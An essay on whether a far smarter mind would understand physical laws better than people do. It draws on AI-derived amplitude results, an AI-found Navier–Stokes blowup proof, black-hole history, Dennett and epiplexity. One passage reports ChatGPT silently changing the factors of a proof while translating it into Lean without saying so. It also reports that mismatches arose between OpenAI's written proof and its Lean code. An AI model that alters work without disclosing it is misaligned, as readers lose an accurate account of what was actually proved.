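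OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) describes how the physicists tried again with newer models. They had worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, where the expression has 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro, a publicly available model, found much shorter forms for these cases, identified a pattern in them, and guessed a formula for any number of gluons. An internal OpenAI model then took about 12 hours to find the same formula and prove it. The physicists took a week to check the result and write it up.

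The formula covers the case in which one minus gluon comes in and decays into plus gluons. For *n* gluons, after one strips off some standard factors, the amplitude is a product of *n* − 2 pieces, each of the form

½(±1 ± 1)

where simple comparisons of the momenta settle the signs. For six gluons there are four such pieces. One can see at a glance that the answer must be −1, 0 or 1, and that it is zero if the two signs in any piece disagree. The 32-term expression gives the same values, but nobody could read this off from it. By de Regt's standard, the short formula makes this small corner of the theory more intelligible.

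It is unclear whether the result was a new insight or a trick that the team would soon have found. "Maybe we'd have figured out a clever trick the next day," Strominger told the Harvard Gazette, but he added that maybe they would never have got it. He said he felt at one point as if he were working with a creative person, but acknowledged that the feeling was "all psychological". Alexandru Lupsasca, a physicist at OpenAI and a coauthor, called the result the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI.

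The "next day" seems too modest, because the team are leading experts on amplitudes and had been stuck since at least the previous spring. But the models contributed the simplification and the proof, while the physicists already had the more surprising idea, that the amplitudes were not zero. Others had come close to that idea too. In a comment for OpenAI, Nima Arkani-Hamed said he first ran into these processes about fifteen years earlier. He added that finding simple formulas had always been "fiddly", and that he had long thought computers might do it.

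The central argument takes about a page, and its key step is a fact about weighted averages, so nothing about the result suggests an idea that people can't have. Deutsch would predict this, since people may take a long time to find something they can learn quickly. The result fits the second view just as well, since the physicists now understand the same law a little better.

How much better is less clear. Guevara and colleagues say that the role of these amplitudes in Yang-Mills theory "remains to be understood", and that an even simpler expression may exist. In his comment, Arkani-Hamed says he values simple formulas because they often lead physicists to a deeper structure that makes the simplicity obvious. On this account the formula is more like a clue than an insight, and no person or machine has yet explained why it is so short.

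### From gluons to gravitons

The next result is a better example of a rewriting that may be more than convenient. Three weeks after the gluon announcement, the same five authors extended the work to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) says that GPT-5.2 Pro was given the gluon paper and asked for the gravitational version. The model solved the problem and drafted the paper. It used the directed matrix-tree theorem, which replaces a long sum over branching diagrams with a single determinant. Most of the time between the two papers went into checking and writing.

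As with the gluons, a long sum shrinks in a special region. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero*, find 44 terms for five gravitons in general, which reduce to

([21] + [31] + [41]) ([32] + [42]) [43]

Here the square brackets are numbers like the angle brackets above, calculated from the second spinors.

Guevara and colleagues also address a puzzle about a simplified theory called self-dual gravity. About fifty years ago, Roger Penrose solved the classical version of this theory and found many different solutions. Tree amplitudes are supposed to contain the same information as the classical solutions, in a different form. But physicists had sometimes said that in self-dual gravity these amplitudes vanish for more than three gravitons, which would leave almost nothing to encode Penrose's solutions. Guevara and colleagues answer that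 the amplitudes are nonzero for any number of gravitons. They also show that, in the special region and with some extra assumptions, the symmetry that generates Penrose's solutions also generates the amplitudes, starting from the three-graviton amplitude.

If this is right, it resolves a conflict between two beliefs physicists held about one theory, and connects two bodies of work that had seemed not to match. Kelp would count that as better understanding, and so would most people. A machine that only added up the terms faster would have got the correct amplitudes without finding their connection to Penrose's work.

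Within months, other physicists had rederived or extended the new amplitudes, some with the help of AI. *Amplitudes in self-dual (higher-spin) theories* (2026) matches both the gluon and the graviton results using a different method. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) independently derives why single-minus amplitudes generally vanish and notes the half-collinear exception. Brandhuber and colleagues extended the gluon result to theories with more symmetry. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for most of the calculations and confirmed all of them.

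### Would another mind write the laws as we do?

A much smarter mind might prefer formulations that no person has thought of, or it might end up with Lagrange's and Hamilton's. A small experiment with neural networks offers a little evidence. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) built a network to predict a moving body's acceleration from its position and velocity. For each physical system, the network learned one function of position and velocity. It also learned a single recipe, shared by all the systems, for turning these functions into accelerations. The recipe could combine 172 terms built from a function's derivatives, which allowed a huge number of possible rules, including Lagrange's and Hamilton's.

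Fu and colleagues trained many copies of a neural network, up to 1,000 in one experiment, that differed only in their random starting values. When the copies had seen only a mass on a spring or a simple pendulum, more than 90 percent learned a function that resembled kinetic plus potential energy, as in Hamilton's version. As the researchers added harder systems, such as a body under gravity and a spring at speeds near that of light, the copies shifted toward kinetic *minus* potential energy, as in Lagrange's. On the double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, Lagrange's version scored 0.97 out of 1 for how well it fitted what the networks had learned, and Hamilton's scored 0.73.

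The experiment doesn't support the conclusion that every mind that studied moving bodies would arrive at these two formulations. Each network had to describe a system by a single function and its derivatives, as Lagrange's and Hamilton's versions both do, so it could not have found a completely different kind of formulation. The choice of data also favored Lagrange. Hamilton's rule needs momentum, and a network that receives only velocity can't make it work well on the harder systems. Fu and colleagues say the shift is therefore not very surprising. The networks were also copies of one network, so their results were less independent than those of scientists working separately.

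For a mass on a spring, where the acceleration is just minus the position, one network spread its answer over about 42 terms, which looked nothing like a textbook theory. But many of the terms rose and fell together, so they mostly amounted to one theory written many times over. A machine's version of a law could also look unfamiliar and still be equivalent to one we already have.

People also prefer different versions of the same law. In *Understanding Is Translation*, the physicist who blogs as 4gravitons argues that understanding something means translating it into a form one can work with. According to the post, some people want an algorithm they can run, others want to know where the particles are going, and others want to see an example of a general mathematical structure. A smarter mind would presumably translate the laws into whatever form suited its own abilities, and that form might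 not suit ours.

We could still translate a smarter mind's version of a law into ours, since equivalent formulations have the same physical content. But the translation can lose what made that version easy to think with. If we turn the planet's Hamiltonian back into Newton's equations for two coordinates, every prediction stays the same, but we can no longer see the valley in the effective potential.

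## Whether working out a law's consequences adds understanding

Physicists spend far more time working out the consequences of laws than rewriting the laws, and a smarter mind would presumably be much better at working them out. But it is hard to say what anyone gains by doing so. The conclusion of a valid argument cannot be false when its premises are true. Someone who accepts the premises has therefore already ruled out everything the conclusion rules out, so she seems to learn nothing by drawing the conclusion.

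The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction". The problem is most serious for a theory that Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel developed in the early 1950s, which measures the information in a statement by the possibilities it excludes. By that measure, a person who knows the equation for a dropped ball gets no information from the fact that falling from four times the height takes twice as long. Mathematical theorems carry no information at all, because they are true in every possible case and so exclude nothing.

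A similar problem affects theories of knowledge, and Hintikka was partly responsible for it. In *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), he treated a person as knowing a statement if it is true in every situation that fits what she knows. Anything that follows from the statement is also true in all those situations, so she knows that too, however long the proof. Philosophers call this idealization logical omniscience. A logically omniscient student would need no mathematics lessons and would know every consequence of Newton's laws as soon as she learned them.

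No person is logically omniscient, but a smarter mind would be closer to it than we are. If a logically omniscient mind would have nothing left to understand about a law except why it holds, then a mind comes to understand a law by working out its consequences. But someone could know many consequences and still not see how they fit together, like the person with the litmus paper.

### Possibilities that only look possible

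In the following years, Hintikka worked out his own answer to the scandal, which was to distinguish two kinds of information. Suppose Ann learns that a village has a hundred people. It follows that somebody there is taller than nobody else in the village, but at first she might think that everyone could be taller than someone. If she considers two villagers at a time, nothing looks wrong, because the first can be taller than the second and the second can be taller than some third person. But each new person in the chain has to be shorter than all the earlier ones, so the hundredth has nobody left to be taller than.

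The village in which everyone is taller than someone was never possible. Hintikka's "depth information" counts only consistent descriptions, so Ann has as much of it before her deduction as after. His "surface information" also counts descriptions whose contradictions have not yet appeared at a given level of complexity, which depends roughly on how many individuals one considers in relation to one another. When Ann considers enough villagers to find the contradiction, she can rule out a description she had left open, and her surface information increases.

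This is a good account of how a person can know a law and still be surprised by it. It fits some other cases badly. The clues in a sudoku leave only one way to fill the grid, and no new individuals come into the reasoning, so on Hintikka's measure the solver gains nothing, even if the puzzle took her all evening. (Another approach measures the information that a computation creates for an observer with limited time.)

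The measure also ignores how Ann reached her conclusion. Her neighbor Ben might reach the same one by thinking of the shortest person in the village, who isn't taller than anyone. Both have ruled out the same possibility, so they have gained the same surface information. But Ben can see that the size of the village doesn't matter as long as it is finite, while Ann may have to start again for a village of two hundred. Ben seems to understand better why the conclusion is true.

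### How Schwarzschild's solution became a black hole

The history of black holes is a much longer case of people failing to see what followed from equations they already had. Einstein completed the equations of general relativity, his theory of gravity, in November 1915. (He added a term in 1917, but it makes no difference here.) Within weeks the astronomer Karl Schwarzschild, then serving in the German army, found an exact solution for the space around a spherical mass, which appeared in print in 1916. In the form that students now learn, something goes wrong at a distance from the center of

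*r*ₛ = 2*GM*/*c*²

where *M* is the mass and *c* is the speed of light. At that distance one term in the solution becomes zero and another becomes infinite. For the sun, *r*ₛ is about 3 kilometers. The real sun is far larger, and the solution applies only outside it, so most physicists thought they could ignore the problem.

Physicists today describe *r*ₛ as the edge of a black hole, from which nothing can escape. One can see why by following a flash of light. In Schwarzschild's solution with the usual time coordinate *t*, light that moves directly outward or inward obeys

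d*r*/d*t* = ±*c*(1 − *r*ₛ/*r*)

with the plus sign for outward. Both speeds fall to zero at *r*ₛ, so light coming from outside seems to slow down forever and never arrive. In 1921, the French mathematician Paul Painlevé wrote down a version of the solution with a different time coordinate, *T*. In his version the rule is

d*r*/d*T* = ±*c* − *c*√(*r*ₛ/*r*)

Now the inward light crosses *r*ₛ. (Its rate there is −2*c*, but this is only the rate at which one coordinate changes with another, and no light overtakes other light.) The outward light stands still at *r*ₛ. Closer in, the rate is negative even with the plus sign, and at half of *r*ₛ it is about −0.41*c*. So a flash of light aimed outward from inside *r*ₛ moves toward the center.

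The algebra takes a line or two, and anybody could have done it in 1921. Painlevé took the disagreement between the two versions as a sign of trouble in Einstein's theory, and did not conclude that Schwarzschild had found a region from which light can't escape. Few people noticed when Georges Lemaître pointed out in 1933 that the infinity at *r*ₛ comes from the choice of coordinates, much as longitude is undefined at the North Pole although the ice there is ordinary.

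In 1939, Einstein argued in a paper that such objects could not exist. He considered a cluster of particles circling their common center and showed that they would need to reach the speed of light before the cluster was small enough to form one. But he had assumed that the cluster holds itself up. In the same year, Robert Oppenheimer and Hartland Snyder used the same equations to work out how a ball of matter collapses when it has no pressure to hold it up. They found that someone falling with the matter passes *r*ₛ in a finite time, while a distant observer sees the collapse slow down and never reach *r*ₛ. For years afterwards, some physicists spoke of "frozen stars".

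David Finkelstein finally described *r*ₛ as a one-way boundary in 1958. In 1965, Roger Penrose proved that once a collapsing star has a region where even outgoing light is squeezed inward, a singularity must form, whether or not the star is perfectly round. The name "black hole" caught on after John Wheeler used it in a lecture in 1967, half a century after Schwarzschild's paper.

Some of what people lacked was not in Einstein's equations. They needed the physics of dense matter, from which Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar had shown around 1930 that a burnt-out star above a certain mass can't support itself in the usual way. Astronomers also found quasars in the 1960s, which gave people a reason to take collapsed objects seriously. But Finkelstein's contribution needed no new data. People had lacked the idea of defining a boundary by whether a signal can ever get out, and the habit of asking which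 features of a solution depend on the coordinates.

A skeptic can correctly say that these ideas only helped people find consequences that were there all along. A logically omniscient mind would have known those consequences in 1915. Every other mind has to choose which consequences to work out, and the equations alone don't show which ones are interesting. Once physicists had the idea of a horizon, as they call the boundary, they knew what to ask about each new solution. Undergraduates now learn in a few lectures what Einstein got wrong in 1939. Deutsch would expect this, but it also looks like a real improvement in how well people understand one set of equations.

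### Can a smooth flow reach infinite speed?

The equations of fluid flow are older than Einstein's. Claude-Louis Navier and George Gabriel Stokes developed them in the nineteenth century by applying Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid that can't be compressed, with its density set to 1, they are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = −∇*p* + ν∇²*u* + *f*

∇ · *u* = 0

Here *u* is the velocity at each place and time, *p* is the pressure, and ν is the viscosity, which is high for honey and low for water. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. It has two parts because the flow may be changing over time and the parcel may be moving to a place where the flow is different. The right side lists what accelerates the parcel: pressure that is higher on one side than the other, friction with neighboring fluid, and an outside force *f*, such as gravity or a propeller.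 The second equation requires that as much fluid leaves any small region as enters it.

A much simpler equation shows how the speed of a flow that starts out smooth could become infinite somewhere in a finite time. Suppose a quantity *v* grows at the rate *v*², starting from 1 at *t* = 0. Then *v* = 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1. Adding friction changes the rate to *v*² − 2*v*, and *v* then falls toward zero. In a fluid, the term (*u* · ∇)*u* corresponds to *v*², since it contains the velocity twice, and viscosity corresponds to friction. The question is whether viscosity always prevents the speed from becoming infinite.

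The total energy of the motion does not settle it. The (*u* · ∇)*u* term moves energy from place to place without creating any, so the energy stays finite, but a finite amount of energy could still pile up in a tiny region. In 1934, Jean Leray proved that solutions exist in a generalized sense, without showing that they stay smooth. Tao (2014) then altered the equations by averaging that term in a way that kept the energy balance, and built a smooth solution of the altered equations that blows up. So nobody could prove that real solutions stay smooth by using only the energy balance and the standard estimates, because the same proof would apply to the altered equations, where the conclusion is false. (He also proposed a way to carry the blowup over to the true equations, which relied on flows that can imitate a computer.)

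Tao's result is a consequence of a law that nobody uses, but mathematicians learned from it why the energy arguments had not worked so far for the law they do use. They could then stop trying to improve those arguments.

Charles Fefferman's official statement of the Millennium Prize problem lets a solver prove any one of four claims. Claims A and B are that a smooth flow always stays smooth when there is no outside force. Claims C and D are that some flow breaks down when a smooth outside force is allowed. A and C concern a fluid that fills all of space, while B and D concern one that repeats periodically in every direction.

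### How the vortex blows up

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of C and D. Its paper, *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes*, describes a fluid that starts at rest. A smooth force acts on the fluid only within a limited region and for a limited time. The kinetic energy stays bounded, but the highest speed grows without limit as *t* approaches 1.

The outside force helps because one can choose a motion first and then define the force to fit it. For a ball following any path, however odd, if one defines the upward push of a hand as the ball's mass times its acceleration, plus its weight, Newton's law holds automatically. A finite push still can't make the ball infinitely fast, because its acceleration would have to grow without limit and nothing else in the equation could balance it. In a fluid, pressure and viscous forces can also grow without limit, so they could balance the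 acceleration. One can choose a flow, put it into the Navier–Stokes equations and define *f* as whatever is left over. The hard part is finding a flow that blows up while these terms cancel so exactly that *f* and all its derivatives stay smooth.

The flow that OpenAI's system found is a vortex around a vertical axis. Fluid spirals inward, and because it can't pile up at the center, it leaves upward and downward along the axis. As it moves inward it spins faster, for the same reason that a skater spins faster when she pulls in her arms. Viscosity carries some of the spin back out, but not enough to stop the increase. If τ is the time left before the blowup, the core changes roughly like this, leaving out constants:

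- radius: √τ
- height: √τ/τʰ
- speed: 1/(√τ · τʰ)

Here *h* is a fixed positive number less than 0.01, so τʰ changes very slowly. When the time left falls by a factor of 100, the core becomes about ten times narrower, slightly less than ten times shorter and slightly more than ten times faster. Its volume falls by a factor of about a thousand. Kinetic energy is proportional to the volume times the square of the speed, so the core's energy falls by a factor of about ten even as its speed grows without limit.

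This core has to join calmer fluid outside, where the speed decreases with distance from the axis. In the ring where they meet, the terms don't cancel, and the leftover force would become infinite. To fix this, the system added small ripples to the ring. A tiny outside force starts each ripple, which then grows by taking energy from layers of fluid that slide past one another, until viscosity damps it out. The ripples' velocities average to zero around the ring, but the momentum they carry does not. Some fluid moves outward spinning faster than average, and some moves inward spinning slower, so both motions carry spin outward. With two families of ripples and a long series of corrections, this transport cancels the infinite part of the leftover force.

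One consequence, short enough to check by hand, is that no amount of viscosity rules out blowup, though one might have guessed that a sticky enough fluid would be safe. If we start with the flow for viscosity 1, stretch all distances by √ν, and multiply all velocities and the force by √ν, then every term in the first equation grows by √ν. (The pressure grows by a factor of ν.) The stretched flow is therefore a solution for viscosity ν, and it blows up at the same moment. In a fluid 10,000 times as viscous as water, roughly like honey, the vortex would be 100 times as wide and 100 times as fast as in water.

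### Where the idea came from

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company started work on the problem after hearing rumors on September 1 that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. It gave the problem's four versions to separate groups of AI agents running on an unreleased model. About 100 agents first proved that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and reached its proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

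People had supplied an important part of the approach. Howlett explains in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* that most experts left the outside force out of the equations because they assumed it made no difference to whether a flow could blow up. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa thought the force might offer a way to solve the problem. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they combined an infinite series of harmless flows into one that blows up, but the force they needed was not smooth. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used AI models to extend this work, and announced a smooth-force blowup for the Euler equations about twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement.

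Buckmaster told NPR that he believes OpenAI had been tipped off about the pair's approach (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, but cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. OpenAI acknowledges that the pair were first with the forced Euler result. Either way, people had already thought of looking at the force, just as they had already suspected that the gluon amplitudes were not zero.

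### A checked proof and an explanation that may not match

Lean's approval establishes that the theorem is true, but not that the 166 pages of English and mathematics published with the Lean code give the right reasons for it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) illustrate the difference with a school exercise in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The claim is that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a bad proof, which factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked for a version in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without saying that it had changed them. A student who saw only that Lean had accepted "her" proof would know that the claim is true but still have the wrong reason for it.

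The mismatches that Hansen's team found in OpenAI's work are subtler. One lemma uses derivatives of one function to bound another function and its derivatives up to order *m*. The written proof needs derivatives up to order *m* + 4, but the closest theorem in the Lean code needs *m* + 5, so the code proves a weaker result than the written one. Elsewhere, the written proof and the code use different arguments to get different bounds on an effect of pressure. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and Hansen told Hindustan Times that he thinks the code contains a solution.

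They blame the way AI systems do this kind of translation. The system keeps revising its Lean proof until the program accepts it, and nothing in that process rewards it for following the written argument. If the written argument contains an error, the process even rewards finding a different proof. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but someone who wants to know why it is true has to check the explanation separately.

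### What people learned about water

Water will never do what OpenAI's vortex does. The vortex's core eventually becomes narrower than a molecule, and by then the equations no longer describe water, because they treat a fluid as continuous. The flow also eventually exceeds the speed of sound, where treating water as impossible to compress is a bad approximation. Freiberger (2026) says in *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?* that aircraft and weather forecasts are safe, because the result doesn't affect the conditions in which people use the equations.

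So the proof taught people almost nothing about water, but it did show, from the Navier–Stokes equations alone, that those equations can fail. If we had only the equations and had never heard of atoms, the vortex would be a reason to suspect that they left something out. That is worth knowing about a law, even though in this case physicists had known about atoms for more than a century.

There is a good case that the result only added one more fact, without improving anyone's understanding of the equations. The computer programmer John D. Cook, in *Navier-Stokes in the news*, describes the problem as one of proving theoretical properties of little practical interest. The answer was also not much of a surprise, and confirming what most experts had already guessed changes few of their beliefs. Just before OpenAI's announcement, *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible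 porous medium*, a post on Tao's blog What's new, had described such flows as widely expected to exist.

Many mathematicians also found the written proof very hard to learn from. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract "any human understanding" from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that it does not show which parts are important and which are routine. Tao had already warned of this in a September 3 post, writing that a mostly AI-generated solution might contaminate the problem "as a source of further advances". eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) reproduces part of the post.

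But the paper contains much more than the answer that blowup is possible. It begins with several pages on the physics of the vortex, and a person who has followed them can explain how the speed becomes infinite while the energy does not, and what the ripples are for. She can also answer a few questions about what would happen in different circumstances, which is the kind of test de Regt favors. For a thicker fluid, she can stretch the vortex, and she knows that without the ripples the force would have to become infinite. Someone who had only guessed correctly that blowup was possible could not do any of this.

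The second reading seems right about the mechanism, and the first seems right about the bare theorem. Mathematicians could have had the theorem without the mechanism if OpenAI had released only the Lean code. So far, the mechanism accounts for only one carefully built flow. Nobody can yet look at an arbitrary flow and predict whether it will blow up, whereas a physicist can now look at a solution of Einstein's equations and ask where its horizon is. In that respect, people may be about where they were with Schwarzschild's solution in 1921, when they had the right formulas but not yet the best way to think about them.

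A newer proof already offers a chance to test how far the understanding extends. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that on November 20 Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page proof that a smooth flow can blow up with no outside force. The proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released. In September, OpenAI's system could use a smooth force to absorb whatever was left over, but the new problem has no such force, so nothing may be left over. If people who have studied the September vortex can explain which parts of it still work without the force, and why, they will have learned more from it than that it exists.

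## Whether a stronger mind would still need large-scale concepts

The horizon of a black hole and the vortex in OpenAI's fluid are large-scale concepts. The basic equations describe what happens from point to point and contain no term for either. People rely on such concepts partly because they can't calculate everything point by point, so a mind with far more calculating power might need fewer of them. A mind with unlimited calculating power might need only the quantities in the laws. That would surprise anyone who expects a smarter mind to have richer ideas than ours.

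### A world with one law

Around 1970, the mathematician John Conway invented a toy world in which it is easy to compare the two ways of thinking. His Game of Life takes place on a grid of square cells, each of which is either on or off. A cell has eight neighbors, counting the diagonal ones. At every tick of a clock, all the cells change at once according to a single law:

- If exactly two of a cell's neighbors are on, the cell stays as it is.
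- If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next tick, whatever it was before.
- Otherwise, the cell is off at the next tick.

The law has no exceptions, and anyone who knows the whole board at one tick can work out every later one. Here is what happens to a group of five cells known as a glider (# means on):

```
start      tick 1     tick 2     tick 3     tick 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
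. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At the start, the topmost cell has only one neighbor that is on, so it goes off at tick 1. By tick 4, the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell to the right. No cell has moved, because cells only switch on and off. *The Existence of Software* therefore describes what moves as a higher-level object.

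Suppose two minds want to know where a glider will be after 400 ticks on an otherwise empty board of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. One mind computes every cell, which means applying the law 400 million times. (If it updates only the 25 cells in and around the glider, it still applies the law 10,000 times.) The other mind knows that a glider moves one cell diagonally every four ticks, and answers at once that it will be 100 cells down and 100 to the right.

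The second mind takes a small risk because, as Dennett points out in *Real Patterns* (1991), rules about gliders hold only if nothing interferes. Another pattern, the eater, can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself, and stray cells can wreck either of them. Conway's law covers all of these cases without exception.

Dennett's most striking example is a much larger pattern, a universal computer that uses streams of gliders as its tape. People have proved that one can be built on the board. Dennett quotes an estimate that a version that could also copy itself would take about 10¹³ cells, which would fill a screen about three kilometers across if each cell were a millimeter wide. Such a machine could play chess against itself. Someone who realized this could guess its next move by looking for a good chess move, whereas working cell by cell would mean following trillions of cells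 through hundreds of thousands of ticks, or roughly a billion billion updates.

### Martians on Wall Street

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised the same issue about people. He imagined Martians so intelligent that they can predict everything we do from physics alone, without supposing that anyone believes or wants anything. They see clouds of particles where we see brokers and buildings, and they can work out the closing figure of the Dow Jones index days in advance. Nozick suggested that our beliefs might then be only something that observers with our limitations read into us.

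Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. In his example, they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. He could have dialed with another finger or used other words, among countless other variations, and placed the same order with the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see this, Dennett says, they have "failed to see a real pattern". He compares them to someone who has studied one spark plug in every detail but doesn't realize that a different device in the same socket would run the engine just as well.

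He also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human, who both listen as Mrs. Gardner answers her telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within an hour with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating every turn and near-collision on the way, and the human's success without those calculations looks like magic to it.

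The contest shows that the human has a good shortcut, but a Martian who can do the calculation doesn't need one. The stockbroker is the better example, because the Martians can predict everything he does and still not know which details mattered. They could find out by calculating what would have happened if he had used another finger, then another, and so on, but they don't need to do this to predict the actual future. Similarly, Laplace's intelligence knew how every ball fell but had no reason to compare the falls.

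### Are patterns only aids for weak minds?

A skeptic can say that gliders are like constellations, whose stars are often at very different distances from us and which we group because of how they look from here. Runestone Academy's textbook chapter *Realism* considers this view and answers that a hurricane is also just a pattern of air flow, yet we name hurricanes and think of them as real. That answer is incomplete, since the skeptic may say the same about hurricanes. But hurricanes and gliders support predictions in a way that constellations don't. If we know that a glider is heading for an eater, we can say what will happen next.

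Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it", so his test doesn't depend on anyone's limitations. He prints pictures made of 900 dots, mostly in blocks of ten black and ten white. Listing the dots one at a time takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Stating the rule "ten black, ten white" and listing the few dots that break it takes far fewer. A glider's journey passes this test easily.

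However, a law passes this test too. The starting position and Conway's law together are hard to beat as an exact description of everything that happens on a crowded board. Working out what happens from that description takes a long time, but this isn't a problem for a mind that can do it instantly. Dennett says in a footnote that predictions from physics beat the higher-level ones but usually require an unbearable amount of computation. A mind that could easily do that computation would not need gliders to predict cells.

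So Dennett seems right that the patterns would exist no matter who was looking, and the skeptic seems right that a strong enough mind could predict without them. But a mind also needs large-scale concepts to ask or answer questions about large-scale things. If someone asks the cell-by-cell mind whether a glider will reach the corner, it can't answer from a full list of cells unless it can recognize which arrangements are gliders. In the same way, the Martians could predict every ink mark in tomorrow's newspaper, but they couldn't ask whether the broker regretted his order, or answer the question, unless they knew what regret was.

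Dennett noticed a flaw of this kind in his own story. The Martian in the contest treats the human as an opponent who is trying to win, so it already has the concepts of belief and desire. He argues that any being that makes predictions and communicates them must apply those concepts at least to itself. This argument is plausible for belief, but it doesn't extend to gliders or hurricanes, which a mind could ignore without inconsistency.

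### Insight for a mind that calculates instantly

Under De Regt's test, a theory is intelligible to someone who can foresee its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. The test gives strange results for a mind that calculates instantly. If the mind always calculates, it fails, even though it never gets an answer wrong. If we drop the words "without exact calculation", the mind passes merely because it is fast.

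We can keep most of the point of the test by asking about every case at once. A mind that has tracked a billion gliders doesn't yet know that every glider on an empty board will travel diagonally forever. To know this, it has to notice that the law is the same at every place and every tick, so when the shape reappears after four ticks, the same thing must happen again. A fast calculator can notice this as well as we can, but not by tracking another billion gliders.

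The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's account in *Understanding as Compression* seems better suited to such minds. He holds that one person understands something better than another to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. One of his examples is a fellow student who memorized an entire logic proof for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten one step in the middle. An experienced logician remembers a few rules and the general strategy, and works out the rest.

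One objection to Wilkenfeld's account of understanding is that people with excellent memories don't need to compress anything. He replies that a good memory doesn't stop anyone from also having the compressed version. He knows the multiplication table up to 12 by heart, but he also knows that multiplication is repeated addition. He adds that even God could store things both ways. His reply shows that a mind with ample memory could have understanding in his sense, but not that it would have any reason to want that understanding.

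Wilkenfeld's main reason for compressing is that measurements contain errors. A complicated curve that passes through every data point also fits the errors, so it tends to predict new data badly. A simpler curve that narrowly misses most of the points often does better. This is a good reason for scientists to compress while they are still looking for a law, but it matters little once the law is fixed and correct, because exact calculations from that law contain no measurement errors.

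His account also has a surprising consequence for Laplace's intelligence. It could keep just the laws and one set of initial conditions, and generate everything else on demand. Hardly any representation could be shorter, so it would understand the whole world extremely well without a single large-scale concept. Wilkenfeld does require the information to be of a kind that is useful in the context, and he requires some knowledge of which information is relevant. A client who wants to know whether her order went through has no use for the positions of the broker's electrons. This brings the large-scale concepts back in, but only for a mind that takes an interest in clients and orders. (Wilkenfeld is also describing understanding as people have it, so he might not want to apply his account to such a mind at all.)

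### How much is there for a limited mind to learn?

If the value of large-scale concepts depends on how much a mind can calculate, it would help to measure the two together. In January 2026, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is the amount of structure an observer with limited computing time can learn from data.

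The definition starts with a program *P* that assigns a probability to every possible set of data *X*. The program must finish within a time limit *T*. Its total cost in bits is its own length, |*P*|, plus the number of bits one still needs, on average, to specify the actual data once one has the program's probabilities. Let *P*\* be the program with the lowest total cost. Then

epiplexity: *S*(*X*) = |*P*\*|

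time-bounded entropy: *H*(*X*) = average of log₂ 1/*P*\*(*X*)

Epiplexity is the length of the best program, and entropy is whatever still looks random to an observer who uses that program. For a thousand tosses of a fair coin, the best program gives every sequence the same probability. This program is very short, so the epiplexity is close to zero and the entropy is a thousand bits. For a string that alternates 0 and 1, both epiplexity and entropy are close to zero.

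Pseudorandom numbers, which computers use in cryptography, show why the time limit matters. A short program produces them from a short secret key. An observer with unlimited time could try every key, and would find almost no information in the numbers beyond the key itself. Finzi and colleagues prove that to an observer with a realistic time limit, a good generator's output is nearly all entropy, with almost no structure to learn.

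Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks to predict the data, then estimate the program's length from how the predictions improve during training. Roughly, if a network's predictions keep improving by a lot for a long time, it is learning a lot of structure.

Finzi and colleagues tried this on worlds even simpler than Conway's. An elementary cellular automaton is a single row of cells, and each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbors. Those three cells can be on or off in eight combinations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, which people refer to by number. The researchers took random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Each dataset contained 100 million tokens, the units of data that language models process.

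| Rule | What each cell does at the next step | Epiplexity | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | takes the opposite of its left neighbor's state | low | low |
| 30 | takes the opposite of its left neighbor's state if it or its right neighbor is on, and otherwise copies its left neighbor | low | highest |
| 54 | switches if at least one neighbor is on, and otherwise stays the same | high | medium |

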